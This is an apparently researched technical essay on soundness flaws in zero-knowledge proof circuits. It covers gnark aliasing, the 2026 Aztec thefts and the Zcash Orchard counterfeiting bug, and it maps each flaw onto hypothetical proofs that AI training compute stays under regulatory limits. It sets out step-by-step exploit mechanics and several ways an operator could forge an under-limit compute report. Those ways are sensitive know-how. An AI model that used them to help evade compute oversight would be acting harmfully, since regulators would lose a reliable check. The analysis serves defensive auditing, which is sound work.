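Gnark is a Go library for writing circuits. Its comparison functions, Cmp and IsLess, split both numbers into bits and compare the bits. By default they used the full bit width of the field. GitHub's *gnark unsoundness in variable comparison / non-unique binary decomposition* (2023), the advisory for CVE-2023-44378, confirms that a small value *a* then had a second valid form, *a* + *p*, where *p* is the field prime. A malicious prover could therefore prove that *a* was less than *b* when it was greater.

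Whether this helps an operator depends on which number has the alias. Suppose the true total is 3 × 10^26 and the limit is 10^26. The operator can choose either form of either number:

| Bits of the total | Bits of the limit | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 < 10^26 | False |
| p + 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | p + 3 × 10^26 < 10^26 | False |
| 3 × 10^26 | p + 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 < p + 10^26 | True |
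| p + 3 × 10^26 | p + 10^26 | p + 3 × 10^26 < p + 10^26 | False |

An alias for the total only makes it larger, so it doesn't help an operator claim to be below the limit. An alias for the limit raises the limit by p, which puts every possible total below it. The attack therefore works only if the circuit splits the limit into bits that the operator supplies. That happens if the limit is a public input and the developer passes it to IsLess with the total. The regulator would still see the correct limit of 10^26 among the public inputs, because the false form exists only in the witness. If the designer writes the bits of the limit into the circuit as constants, the operator can't substitute an alias.

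The directions are reversed for a rule that sets a minimum. If an operator had to prove that its declared workloads add up to at least the capacity of its data centres, an alias for the declared total would let it pass while declaring almost nothing. An alias for the capacity would not help it.

GitLab's *CVE-2023-44378* (2023) credits Marcin Kostrzewa of the software company Reilabs with reporting the fault, which affected all gnark versions before 0.9.0. The fix compares the bits with the prime and rejects any form that is too large. Gnark's separate comparison package was not vulnerable and lets the developer limit the number of bits. Limiting the bits is the simplest protection for a threshold proof, since an 87-bit number has no alias in BN254. Neither advisory mentions an attack.

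The problem later recurred on a smaller scale in a gnark function that converted bytes to field elements. The function rejected byte strings above the prime but accepted one exactly equal to it, so zero had two accepted byte encodings. The change *fix: enforce strict < modulus for native byte conversions* corrected this.

### Lengths that nobody checked

In circomlib, the developer who uses LessThan has to check the inputs. Scroll, a system that proves batches of Ethereum transactions, had a comparison circuit that left part of its own work to the developers who used it. The prover supplied an answer (1 for less than, 0 otherwise) and a list of bytes, and the circuit checked that

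a − b + answer × 256^N = the number spelled by the N bytes

With one byte, a = 70 and b = 50, the correct answer is 0 and the byte is 20. The false answer 1 would require a "byte" of 276, which a range check would reject. The comparison circuit did not include that check, but Chaliasos and colleagues explain that developers working on other parts of Scroll's code assumed it did, which led to serious vulnerabilities. A Zellic audit reported the fault, and Scroll moved the range check into the comparison circuit.

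A missing length check can also give one object several identifiers. Aztec, a private payment system on Ethereum, stores each hidden amount in a numbered position. To prevent double spending, its circuit derived a one-time code from the position and published it when the owner spent the money. The circuit treated positions as 32-bit numbers, but no constraint enforced that length. An owner could add multiples of 2^32 to the position, get a new code each time, and spend the same money repeatedly. Aztec's team found the fault and added the check.

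The same fault could let an operator leave out a chip. Suppose a threshold circuit requires as many different chip numbers as there are chips on the register. Without a length check, the operator could enter an idle chip twice, as numbers 7 and 7 + 2^32, and leave out a busy one.

Polygon's zkEVM, a circuit that proves Ethereum programs ran correctly, required the remainder in a division to be smaller than the number being divided instead of the divisor. The security firm Spearbit found that the circuit could accept 9 with a remainder of 11 as the result of dividing 101 by 10. Polygon corrected the check.

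The zkEVM developed by Scroll and the Ethereum research team PSE had another fault. It computed remainders by checking an equation only up to multiples of 2^256, where Ethereum's machine word wraps. A prover could therefore falsely show that 2^255 is divisible by 3, with 2^255 as the quotient, because 3 × 2^255 is 2^256 + 2^255, which wraps to 2^255. PSE's security team found the fault, and the fix adds a constraint that rules out the overflow.

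A comparison is useless unless the constraints enforce its result. In Summa's proof that an exchange's assets cover its liabilities, the circuit required the result to match another witness value. Summa's software always set that value to 1, but a dishonest exchange could set it to 0 and prove that it was solvent when it was not. Summa's team found the mistake and replaced the witness value with the constant 1. Ootani describes a more basic mistake in a prototype for proving that someone is near a place. Ordinary software worked out whether the person was close enough, and no constraint checked its answer, so a person at any distance could pass.

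Veridise found the same omission in signature-checking circuits used by a Succinct Labs blockchain bridge. The circuit made ten comparisons to check that the parts of a public key and a signature were within range, but it never used the results. The fix requires the ten outputs to sum to 10. The fault matters for threshold proofs because their signature checks also depend on keys and signatures that the operator supplies.

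*ZK Bug Tracker* records no exploit of any of these faults.

### Totals in deployed circuits

There appears to be no public record of a deployed circuit in which a total of amounts wrapped around the field prime. The closest match is the payment system that Zellic audited, where two outputs, a and p − a, added up to zero. Zellic did not say whether the system was live at the time. In that system, a wrap created money when a user split an amount, but could only destroy it when a user merged two amounts.

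Zellic found that a different kind of total could wrap around in a circuit that verifies batches of other proofs. The circuit added 1 to a length when an optional item was present, then checked that the result did not exceed a maximum. With the item present, a length of p − 1 became 0 and passed the check. Zellic rated the fault as low severity because a false length also changed the circuit's identifier, so an attacker was unlikely to profit.

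Binance's proof of solvency was deployed, but its totals could overflow a 64-bit slot rather than the prime. The more serious of its two faults was a missing range check on prices. According to the security firm Hacken, which found it, this fault let a prover bypass the check that a customer's debt was no greater than their equity. Ciattaglia and colleagues also noted that the circuit used a modified copy of gnark from September 2022, about a year before the advisory on aliases. The advisory does not list the function that Binance used to compare debt with equity, so the copy's age alone doesn't show that the circuit also had the alias fault.

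The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none has occurred. In 2024 Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a system of this kind, but noted that attacks are especially hard to detect when a system hides its data. Most of the faults they collected came from audits, which can show that someone could have proved a false total but not whether anyone did.

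## Aztec, June 2026: proofs checked against the wrong data

In four days in June 2026, attackers used faults of this kind to steal about $2.2 million from each of two retired payment systems built by Aztec Labs, the company behind the payment system with the missing 32-bit check. The *Newsletter* (2026) of BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, puts the total at about $4.35 million. In February 2026, verifiers at Veil Cash, FoomCash and Dusk had accepted forged proofs. The Aztec verifiers worked correctly and accepted valid proofs, but the systems paid out on different data from what those proofs described.

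*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) explains that nobody can present the same proof with a different public input without breaking soundness, provided that the circuit wires the input in correctly. If a number is only sent alongside the proof and isn't a public input, someone can change it and the proof will still verify.

### How the two systems held money

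Both systems were rollups, which process many transactions off the Ethereum blockchain and then post one proof that all of them followed the rules. Users' money sat in a contract, a program on Ethereum that anyone can call. Inside the rollup, hidden records of an amount and its owner, called notes, represented this money.

The rollup kept its notes in a Merkle tree, which hashes the notes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. The contract stored only the root. To show that a note is in the tree, a prover supplies the hash paired with each one on the path from the note to the root, and the circuit recomputes the root from these hashes and the note.

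Aztec's *Rollup Contract*, a specification for the later system, requires the contract to own enough coins to cover every unspent note. The circuit and the contract have to enforce this rule together. The circuit can check that a transaction creates no more value than it destroys, but only the contract can check that a depositor sent it coins, and the contract doesn't have access to the notes.

### 14 June: a count outside the proof

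The first theft hit Aztec Connect, which launched in 2022. To deposit, a user first sent coins to the contract, which recorded them as a pending deposit. When a later batch of transactions included the deposit, the circuit created a note for it and the contract subtracted the amount from the pending deposit. If the user had sent no coins, the subtraction failed and the contract rejected the batch.

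Batches had a fixed number of slots, with padding in the empty ones, so the circuit and the contract both needed to know how many slots held real transactions. BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026) reproduces the code. The circuit took the count, `num_txs`, as a witness value, range-checked it, and treated slot i as real only if `num_txs` was greater than i. Another constraint required the real slots to be exactly the ones that contained a transaction. A prover therefore could not make a proof with a transaction hidden beyond this count.

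But `num_txs` was not a public input. The contract read a separate count, `numTxs`, from a part of the submitted data that the proof did not cover. It gave the full list of transactions to the verifier, then went through the list to settle deposits and withdrawals, stopping after `numTxs` transactions. The contract did not check that the two counts were equal.

The attack took five steps.

1. The attacker made a batch of two transactions, with a harmless transfer in the first slot and a large deposit in the second. The count inside the proof was 2, and the count in the unproved data was 1.
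2. The verifier accepted the proof, and the contract stored the new root. The tree now contained a note for the deposit.
3. The contract settled the first transaction and stopped. It never looked for a pending deposit, so the attacker didn't have to send any coins.
4. The attacker did this for seven different assets, choosing each deposit to match the amount it meant to withdraw.
5. Seven more batches each had an ordinary withdrawal in the first slot, and the contract paid them in full.

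All fourteen batches ran inside a single Ethereum transaction. *$2.19M Drained on Aztec*, by the security company Blockaid, reports that the transaction moved about 909 ether, 270,513 DAI (a coin pegged to the dollar) and five other assets. The next day, someone using a different wallet exploited the same fault to take about $88,000 more.

Early accounts of the cause differed. The security firm CertiK wrote that the contract validated only the beginning of the submitted data, leaving the part that controlled the payments unchecked. Halborn, another security firm, repeated this alongside the mismatch in counts. Later reports support only the mismatch. *Aztec Connect*, an article on Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, quotes Aztec Labs' incident report, which describes a transaction "accepted by the proof, but that the settlement code never processes". Aztec and Blockaid both stress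 that the proof covered slots in groups of 32, however few the batch declared. This fits BlockSec's reading of the code, in which the verified list was also longer than the settled one.

Making the count a public input would have prevented the theft. The contract could also have rejected any batch that contained anything other than padding after the declared count.

*Aztec Yellow Paper* (Gabizon, Williamson and Walton-Pocock, 2021) specified two circuits for the older system, one that bundled transactions and another that bundled those bundles. The transaction count, `num_txs`, is a public input of the first circuit but is not listed among those of the second, whose proof goes to the contract. Similarly, the data that Aztec Connect's specification lists for each batch includes the number of bundles but not the number of real transactions.

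The developers also told the contract's auditors that the rules inside the circuits were not explicitly in scope. An auditor reading only the contract could see where the loop stopped, but stopping there was safe only if the circuit guaranteed that everything later in the list was padding.

For most of the system's life, only approved operators could submit batches. Aztec stopped accepting deposits in March 2023 and said it would stop running the service a year later. On 10 April 2024, an upgrade let anyone submit a batch. L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups, notes that outsiders could then run the rollup with published software. The upgrade meant that users who had not yet withdrawn could still do so, but BlockSec points out that it also let anyone exploit an existing fault.

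### 17 June: one root in two variables

The second theft was from Aztec 2.0, the older system, which went live on 15 March 2021. An operator normally bundled its transactions. The contract also had an emergency exit, called the escape hatch, in case the operator refused to include someone's withdrawal. During set windows, any user could submit a proof for a single transaction and withdraw money directly.

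The escape-hatch circuit used the root for two purposes. It had to check that the notes being spent were in the tree, and it had to show the contract which tree it had used, so that the contract could compare that root with the one it had stored. BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) gives the relevant lines of the code:

- Line 33 creates a witness variable from `old_data_root` and passes it to the part of the circuit that checks the notes.
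- Line 50 creates a second witness variable from the same `old_data_root`.
- Line 88 makes the second variable a public input.

In a circuit, the two variables are separate unknowns, although they look to a programmer like copies of one value. The prover can fill them with different numbers unless an equation forces them to be equal, and this circuit had no such equation. Aztec's software always filled both with the same root, so tests with honest proofs could not reveal the fault, as in the square-root example.

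Call the real root R. The attacker proceeded as follows.

1. It built a Merkle tree of its own, filled with notes for large amounts that belonged to keys it controlled. Call the root of this tree F.
2. It set the first variable to F. The notes were in the invented tree, so the membership check passed. The attacker held the signing keys, so the ownership check passed too.
3. It set the second variable to R. The contract compared this with its stored root and found a match.
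4. The verifier accepted the proof, and the contract paid out.

Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* lists three withdrawals between 18:34 and 18:50 UTC, which took 1,158 ether, 150,000 DAI and 0.47 renBTC, a token meant to track bitcoin. BlockSec dates the theft to 18 June. The next morning someone else took the last 0.76 ether by an unrelated route. During the 2024 shutdown, somebody had registered a default developer test account, whose private key is public, as an approved operator.

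One equation setting the two variables equal would have prevented the flaw. The developers could also have avoided it by creating a single variable and using it in both places.

The 2021 specification described a check that would have stopped the attack. It uses `data_tree_root` for the notes and `old_data_root` for the ledger's current state, and its pseudocode checks that `data_tree_root` belongs to a tree of the ledger's past roots. An invented root would fail this check. Since the attack worked, the deployed circuit cannot have applied the check to the root that the notes used. The code therefore departed from the specification, and a review of the specification alone would have missed the fault.

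BlockSec found the same gap for two other values in the circuit, the owners of the money coming in and going out. Each value appears once in the ownership check and again as a public input, but no constraint requires the two copies to match. BlockSec did not find a practical way to exploit this.

This theft also had competing explanations at first. CertiK observed that the attacker had set the batch size and transaction count to zero at the start of the data, with the real withdrawal figures later, and concluded that the verification and the payment had read different parts of the data. Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, attributed the theft to particular settings of the transaction type and withdrawal amount, according to Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week*. Neither explanation requires an invented tree. BlockSec's analysis the following morning and Aztec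 Labs' incident report both identified the unconnected roots as the cause, and the published code confirms this. According to Rekt, the incident report also noted that the attacker's proof listed a deposit of zero and a withdrawal of 1,158 ether, backed by notes that had never existed.

### Why deleting the circuit did not help

Aztec's developers had removed the escape-hatch circuit from their source code years before the theft. The contract still accepted proofs for it, because the contract checks each proof against a verifying key, and the old circuit's key was still in the deployed verifier. The old code was public, so anyone could rebuild the circuit and make proofs that matched the key.

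Correcting a circuit doesn't solve this problem by itself. Changing a constraint produces a new verifying key, but a verifier that still holds the old key will keep accepting proofs for the faulty circuit. To retire that circuit, someone has to delete its key or switch off the function that uses it.

By June 2026, Aztec Labs could no longer repair either system and could only publish explanations. It had given up administrative control of both in April 2024, after a year of asking users to withdraw. Rekt reports that in 2023, while Aztec Labs still had control, it paid a $450,000 reward for the discovery of a critical flaw in the Aztec Connect code and then fixed it. Blockaid's monitoring system flagged the first attacker's preparations six minutes before the money moved, but no one could pause the contract.

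Aztec Labs had a good reason to give up control. Anyone who can replace a verifying key can install one that accepts false proofs, so users have to trust whoever has that power. Giving up its powers let users withdraw without depending on the company, but it also made any fault in the circuit permanent.

The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) quotes BlockSec as saying that the two bugs were different, though both were "circuit public input binding issues". The escape-hatch fault had been in a public contract for more than five years before someone exploited it.

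### The same faults in a threshold proof

In a threshold proof, the operator's counter log is a close equivalent of Aztec's ledger. Suppose the operator has to file a fingerprint of the log with the regulator during the reporting period, so that it can't rewrite the log afterwards. The fingerprint is the root of a Merkle tree of readings. The circuit uses the root both to check that each reading is in the log and as the public input that the regulator compares with its own copy. If these are two variables and no equation makes them equal, the operator can take its readings from another log.

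The damage depends on what else the circuit checks. Checking signatures inside the circuit takes a lot of computation, so a designer might have a trusted device check each signature when a reading enters the log, and have the circuit check only that the reading is in the log. With that design, the operator can invent every reading. If it ran 10,000 H100s at peak speed for 91 days, the true total is about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly eight times the EU limit. An invented log with readings a tenth as large gives 7.8 × 10^24, and the proof passes with a fingerprint that matches the regulator's own.

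If the circuit does check signatures against registered keys, the operator can't invent readings, but it can still choose among genuine ones. A chip that signs a reading every hour produces about 2,200 in a quarter. If the circuit accepts any of them as the closing reading, the operator can pick one from the second day and leave out the rest of the quarter's work. A circuit that ties the readings to the filed log can require each chip's last entry.

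The same mistake is possible with the list of registered chips. If the circuit checks keys against one fingerprint of the list but gives the regulator a different one, the operator can pass every signature check with self-made keys, as in the attack Nethermind describes.

Reading the chip count from outside the proof would repeat the fault in Aztec Connect. Suppose the circuit adds up the usage of the slots that are switched on, and correctly checks the number of those slots against a witness value. The operator sends the proof with a cover file stating how many chips the proof includes, and the regulator's software compares the number in the file with the register. An operator with 10,000 chips can prove the total for only 1,000 of them, again about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, and write 10,000 in the file. The proof will be valid, and the number in the file will match the register.

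If the count is a public input, the regulator can compare the proved number with the register. A count alone can't stop the operator from entering an idle chip twice. A better circuit would require one usage figure for each entry on the registered list, which would make a separate count unnecessary. The reporting period is a public input for the same reason. If only the cover file gave the date, an operator could resubmit an old proof.

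Developers of AI verification systems face this problem too. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a prototype for proving that a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, produced a given score. Its circuit checks private copies of some public fields but does not derive all of those fields from the full record of the computation. It also does not tie some separately submitted cryptographic data to the private values it checks. The paper lists these gaps as limits on what its proof covers, and an appendix sets out the constraints an extension would need to tie the proof to the full record.

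## Zcash Orchard, 2022 to 2026: one missing constraint

For four years, the circuit for Orchard, the main privacy pool of the cryptocurrency Zcash, was missing a constraint. Aztec's escape hatch had the same kind of gap, with one root stored in two variables and no constraint making them equal. The Aztec thefts were visible on a public ledger as they happened, but nobody can tell from the Zcash blockchain whether anyone exploited the Orchard flaw.

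Zcash divides its coins, called ZEC, among several pools. Coins in the transparent pool are as public as bitcoins, while the shielded pools use zero-knowledge proofs to hide amounts and owners. Orchard, then the newest shielded pool, opened on 31 May 2022. It holds money as notes, as Aztec's systems do, and each note contains its owner's address. The blockchain stores only a cryptographic commitment to each note, which reveals nothing about the contents. To spend a note, the owner publishes a number called a nullifier, with a proof that it was derived from a real note and the owner's secret key. The network records every nullifier and rejects repeats. Because nobody can match a nullifier to its note, this prevents double spending only if each note has exactly one valid nullifier.

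### How the circuit ties a note to one nullifier

BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) sets out the chain of keys involved. A nullifier key, nk, goes into the formula for the nullifier. The same key also goes into the owner's viewing key, ivk, which is a commitment to nk, to the public key that authorises spending, and to a random value. The address in the note contains two points on an elliptic curve, g and pk, related by

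pk = ivk · g

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them, and ivk · g means the sum of ivk copies of g. Computing this multiple is easy, but finding ivk from g and pk is infeasible.

Suppose a spender enters a false nullifier key. The circuit computes a new nullifier and a new viewing key from it. The new viewing key gives a different multiple of g, which doesn't match the pk in the note, so the proof should fail. Only this check against pk stops the spender from using a false key.

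### A loop with its own base point

The circuit checked the equation with a gadget, a reusable piece of circuit, from the halo2 library. The gadget multiplies a point by a number in much the same way as long multiplication in binary. For each bit of the number, it doubles a running total and adds or subtracts the base point, here g. The first and last stages use an addition formula that covers every case, while the long middle stage is a loop that uses a formula with fewer constraints.

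Each row of the loop needs its own copy of the base point. The code wrote these copies with `assign_advice`, which enters a witness value and adds no constraint. According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), another constraint forced the copies to equal one another, but nothing forced them to equal g. A dishonest prover could therefore use any point B′ in the loop, as long as it was the same in every row.

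*Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, an account of the repair on the Zcash community forum, gives the result as a formula. Instead of k · g, the gadget computed

a · g + b · B′

where a and b are the parts of k that the outer stages and the loop handle, so that a + b = k. The prover knows everything here except B′ and can solve for it:

B′ = (pk − a · g) / b

The division is by an ordinary number, modulo the number of points on the curve, so the prover doesn't need to break any cryptography.

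The attack on a note then goes as follows.

1. The attacker, who owns the note, picks a false nullifier key. The circuit derives a nullifier from it that the network has never seen.
2. The circuit derives the matching false viewing key. The constraints on this step were sound, so the attacker can't interfere with it.
3. The attacker solves for B′ and fills the loop with it. The multiplication gives pk, and the check passes.
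4. The network doesn't find the nullifier on its list and accepts the payment. The attacker picks another false key and spends the note again.

To illustrate the third step with small numbers, let whole numbers modulo 97 stand in for the points, so that k · g is ordinary multiplication modulo 97. Let g be 5 and the real viewing key be 12, so pk is 60.

| Nullifier key | Viewing key (a + b) | Point in the loop | Output | Equals pk? |
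|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 (2 + 10) | 5 | 10 + 50 = 60 | Yes |
| False | 45 (5 + 40) | 5 | 25 + 200 = 225, or 31 | No |
| False | 45 (5 + 40) | 13 | 25 + 520 = 545, or 60 | Yes |
| Another false key | 70 (6 + 64) | 52 | 30 + 3,328 = 3,358, or 60 | Yes |

Honest software always puts g in the loop, so tests built on that software never cover the cases in the last two rows, which are two valid spends of the same note.

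An attacker could also have stolen other people's notes, but only after learning the notes' contents, for example by breaking into a wallet program that held the viewing key. The viewing key depends on the public key that authorises spending, so the broken check let an attacker substitute their own public key and sign with the matching private key. According to OSV, keeping the spending key on a separate hardware device would not have protected the owner.

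### The fix

The developers replaced `assign_advice` with `copy_advice` in the first row of the loop. `copy_advice` enters the same value but also adds a constraint that it must equal the original. The other rows needed no change, because the existing constraint already forced them to equal the first. BlockSec notes that the designers could not have written the base point, g, into the circuit as a constant, because it is different for each address.

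The constraint between the rows may have made the gap harder to notice, since a reviewer looking for a constraint on the loop's base point would have found one. zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard*, a later review, describes a related hazard in halo2. Constraints apply only on rows where the developer has switched them on, so a loop that leaves them off for the last row that needs them lets the prover choose a value freely.

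### The reviews that missed it

Electric Coin Co., which then led Zcash's development, commissioned two reviews before the launch. *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021), by the security firm NCC Group, found no serious issue. Its scope included the Orchard code "with the exception of the 'circuit' part". The reviewers studied the same kind of multiplication in Zcash's ordinary software and found that its running time could leak secrets, but they had no reason to check whether a circuit enforced the multiplication.

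The other reviewer, QEDIT, a specialist in zero-knowledge proofs, did examine the circuit, along with the proof system and the curve arithmetic. It worked on them intermittently from April to September 2021. Electric Coin Co.'s *NU5 security assessments complete* reported that neither review had found serious or critical issues.

Least Authority's *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes a third review, a seven-week project in which the security firm ran AI agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 on five Zcash code repositories, including Orchard and halo2. The firm confirmed 11 issues in the Orchard code and two in halo2. Its summary does not mention the missing constraint, and BlockSec says that earlier audits with older models had not found it. Taylor Hornby, an independent security researcher, found it on 29 May 2026, the same day the firm sent its final reports.

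### How Hornby found it

Shielded Labs, an organisation that works on Zcash, hired Hornby in April 2026 to find flaws in the protocol before attackers did. Hornby knew the system well. He had been a security engineer at Electric Coin Co., and NCC Group's 2021 report lists him as a recipient.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby ran it at maximum effort in a set of auditing agents he had built for Zcash, and had them check halo2 and the Orchard circuit for soundness or privacy failures. Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026) gives details from his account. At about 6 p.m. on 29 May, one agent flagged a possible way to spend Orchard notes twice. Hornby used Claude to write an attack on a similar circuit, then tested the problem on the real one.

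The complete attack took about six hours to develop, and Hornby said the model needed only a few hints. He ran it on his own computer, on a private test network with the same validation rules as the live one. Each round doubled the value of a note, and he stopped when the test wallet held more than 10 million ZEC, almost half of the maximum supply of 21 million. Doubling a single coin 24 times would be enough to pass 10 million.

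The comparison with Least Authority's project doesn't isolate the effect of the newer model, because Hornby also had a narrower target. Least Authority had suggested that future audits concentrate on the most security-critical components. BlockSec credits the combination of an expert who knew where to look and a model that could check individual constraints.

### Four days to a repair

Shortly before midnight on 29 May, Hornby reported the flaw to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which maintains the protocol. They confirmed it within hours. But Zcash has no central operator, so the miners who produce blocks and the people who run the network's nodes had to agree to a repair.

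The engineers worked in two stages because the corrected code would have shown attackers where the flaw was. The first stage was a soft fork, an upgrade that only tightens the rules. It made nodes reject every Orchard transaction, which blocked any attack without revealing the flaw. The first activation attempt failed, and the second succeeded on 2 June UTC, late on 1 June in North America. The network was unstable for a few hours while miners switched over.

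The corrected circuit followed on 3 June. Every node had the old verifying key built in, so the change needed a hard fork, an upgrade that makes older software incompatible. By then, Orchard had been closed for about 24 hours. Some forum users later found that their wallets or block explorers were still following the old chain.

Nodes now hold two verifying keys for Orchard, one labelled "insecure" for proofs from before the upgrade and one labelled "fixed" for proofs after it. They need the old key to check the chain's history, but they can't use it to accept new payments. Zcash could retire its faulty circuit because thousands of people could still agree to change the software, whereas no one could change the Aztec contracts.

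Shielded Labs publicly described the flaw on 4 June. ZEC then lost over 40 percent of its value according to BlockSec, or about 60 percent according to Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News.

### Why the proofs can't show past use

This attack takes place entirely in the witness, which the proof hides. The false nullifier key and base point never leave the prover's computer. The network receives a valid proof and a nullifier that looks random, as every nullifier does.

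The network can't recheck four years of old proofs with the corrected circuit either, because each payment would need a new proof and only the payer has the private values to produce one. OSV mentions looking for patterns in the transactions, such as notes that multiply and then merge again, but ordinary private payments vary too much for this to be conclusive.

Theft would leave slightly more evidence, because the real owner would find the note already spent. But the owner might not be able to tell whether the thief had used the flaw or stolen the spending key.

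In Shielded Labs' disclosure, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) judged past exploitation unlikely. They argued that leading cryptographers had missed the flaw for years, that Hornby was among the best in the world at finding such flaws, and that the repair took only days. These arguments suggest that few people could have found the flaw, but they are little evidence of whether one of those few did, since a successful attacker would have kept quiet. The three also advised users not to rely on their assessment.

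### "Unlimited" counterfeiting and the turnstile

Two official descriptions of the damage seem to conflict. Wilcox and colleagues wrote that an attacker could have created "an unlimited amount of counterfeit ZEC within Orchard". According to the advisory, Zcash's turnstile made unlimited inflation of the overall supply impossible.

The turnstile is a public count of the value in each pool. Amounts entering or leaving a shielded pool are visible, although amounts moving inside it are hidden. Every node adds up the deposits, subtracts the withdrawals, and rejects any block that would make a pool's balance negative.

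Suppose two honest users deposit 60 and 40 ZEC in an empty pool. An attacker deposits 10 and uses the flaw to turn them into 80. The notes inside now add up to 180, but the public balance is 110. The attacker withdraws all 80, and the nodes accept this, which leaves a balance of 30. When the user with 60 tries to withdraw them, the nodes refuse because only 30 remain. The two honest users can recover only 30 of their 100 coins, and the attacker has gained the other 70. The total supply of ZEC has not changed.

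Both descriptions are correct, one for value inside the pool and the other for value leaving it. An attacker could create any number of counterfeit notes inside the pool because the turnstile can't detect them, but the turnstile caps total withdrawals at total deposits. The advisory is imprecise where it describes the turnstile as limiting value within the pool. An attacker could also have spent counterfeit notes inside Orchard, and whoever accepted them would now hold coins indistinguishable from real ones.

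Even with the cap, an attacker could in the worst case have taken all the ZEC in Orchard from its other holders. Galaxy Research, part of the financial company Galaxy Digital, reported that Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC, worth roughly $1.7 billion, in late July 2026.

An unbroken turnstile doesn't prove that the pool is sound, either. The advisory says that the count confirmed the total supply, and ZODL's engineers found no sign of unauthorised value. But the same would be true in the example after the attacker had taken out 80 coins. BlockSec notes that small withdrawals would raise no alarm until honest users tried to take out more than the pool had left.

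The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* that there was no way of knowing whether anyone had used the flaw to steal. Zcash's developers have tried to get at least a partial answer from the turnstile, the public count that every coin leaving Orchard now has to pass. On 28 July they opened a new pool, Ironwood, whose circuit has a machine-checked proof, and closed Orchard to deposits and internal payments. By 30 July, about 3.29 million ZEC were still in Orchard. Galaxy Research noted that any shortfall would fall on whoever leaves last. This gives owners a reason to move early, although the first to arrive in Ironwood have fewer other users to hide among.

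Galaxy Research also wrote that if Orchard empties without the turnstile finding an excess, that would prove nobody had used the flaw. This holds only if every owner can still move their coins. ZODL expects in *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* that some coins will never move because people have lost their keys. If owners have lost the keys to 100,000 ZEC, an attacker could withdraw 100,000 counterfeit ZEC in their place, and the turnstile would not refuse any honest user. A balance of exactly zero would then be a sign of counterfeiting. The turnstile can expose a large fraud if most owners withdraw their coins, but it can't rule out one no larger than the amount of lost coins.

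### The same gap in a signature check

A threshold circuit needs the kind of multiplication that failed in Orchard, because it has to check the chips' signatures. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, a chip with public key K signs a reading by producing a point R and a number s. The verifier hashes R, K and the reading to get a number e, and checks that

s · G = R + e · K

where G is a fixed point that everyone uses. The key K differs from chip to chip, so a circuit would compute e · K with a gadget that accepts any base point, as Orchard's did for addresses.

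Suppose that gadget has Orchard's flaw. The operator chooses any reading, picks R and s at random, and solves for the point that, when used in the loop, makes the two sides agree. The circuit finds K on the list of registered chips and accepts the signature, although the chip never signed that reading.

An operator with a true total of 3 × 10^26 operations could cut every chip's reading to 30 percent of its true value and report 9 × 10^25, just under California's limit. None of the protections against wrapping would catch this, because every reading would be in range, every registered chip would appear once, and the readings would be added correctly.

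The flaw was in halo2's shared gadget library and affected all versions before June 2026, so a threshold circuit could have it even if its designer made no mistake. OSV advises other projects that use the library to check every place where the code assigns a value that is supposed to equal a known one.

A threshold circuit has several such places for each chip, including the copy of the signed reading that goes into the sum and the copy of the registered key that the signature check uses.

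A regulator that discovered such a flaw would have no equivalent of Zcash's turnstile, which uses deposits and withdrawals to keep a second, public count, because a threshold proof outputs only one bit. Unlike Zcash, however, the regulator would know who made each proof, so it could ask every operator to prove its past totals again with the corrected circuit. An honest operator could do so if it had kept its signed readings, but one that had invented readings to get under the limit could not.

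## RISC Zero and OpenVM: bugs in general-purpose proving machines

Orchard's flaw was in a gadget that any project could build into its own circuit. A regulator that used a zkVM, a general-purpose proving machine, would share far more code with other projects and would not need to commission a circuit. A programmer would write the threshold calculation in an ordinary language such as Rust, and operators would prove that the program ran correctly. RISC Zero and OpenVM, two of the best-known zkVMs, have both had flaws that could have let an operator prove a false total.

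### How one circuit checks any program

A compiler turns the program into machine instructions, almost always for RISC-V, an open standard instruction set. Each instruction does one small job, such as adding two numbers held in the processor's 32 storage slots, called registers. The operator's computer runs the program and records every step in a table called the execution trace, which becomes the witness.

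Take a limit of 50 and a running total of 40. The next chip has signed a start reading of 100 and an end reading of 130. Leaving out the signature check, the trace has three rows:

| Row | Instruction | First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract the start reading from the end reading | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | Add the usage to the total | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | Test whether the total is below the limit | 70 | 50 | 0 (no) |

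For every row, the circuit has to check four things:

- The instruction is the one the program has at that point.
- Each input is the last value written to the register that the instruction names.
- The result is right for that instruction.
- The next row continues from the correct place in the program.

These constraints describe the instruction set, so one circuit works for every program and takes the program as data. A fingerprint of the compiled program, which RISC Zero calls an image ID, ties the proof to that program. A regulator would keep the approved program's fingerprint and reject proofs about any other program.

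The constraints have to reproduce a processor's arithmetic exactly, including its wrapping. On a 32-bit processor, 4,000,000,000 + 500,000,000 gives 205,032,704 because the register wraps at 2^32. The circuit must accept that answer and reject the ordinary sum, 4,500,000,000. Field arithmetic wraps at p instead, so designers split each number into bytes, range-check the bytes and use them to reproduce the processor's arithmetic.

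*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses a missing range check in OpenVM as its main example. An instruction that adds −1 stores the constant in 12 bits as 4,095, which the circuit split into 255 + 15 × 256. The circuit didn't check that the upper part was below 16, so a prover could enter 31 instead of 15, and the instruction would then use 8,191.

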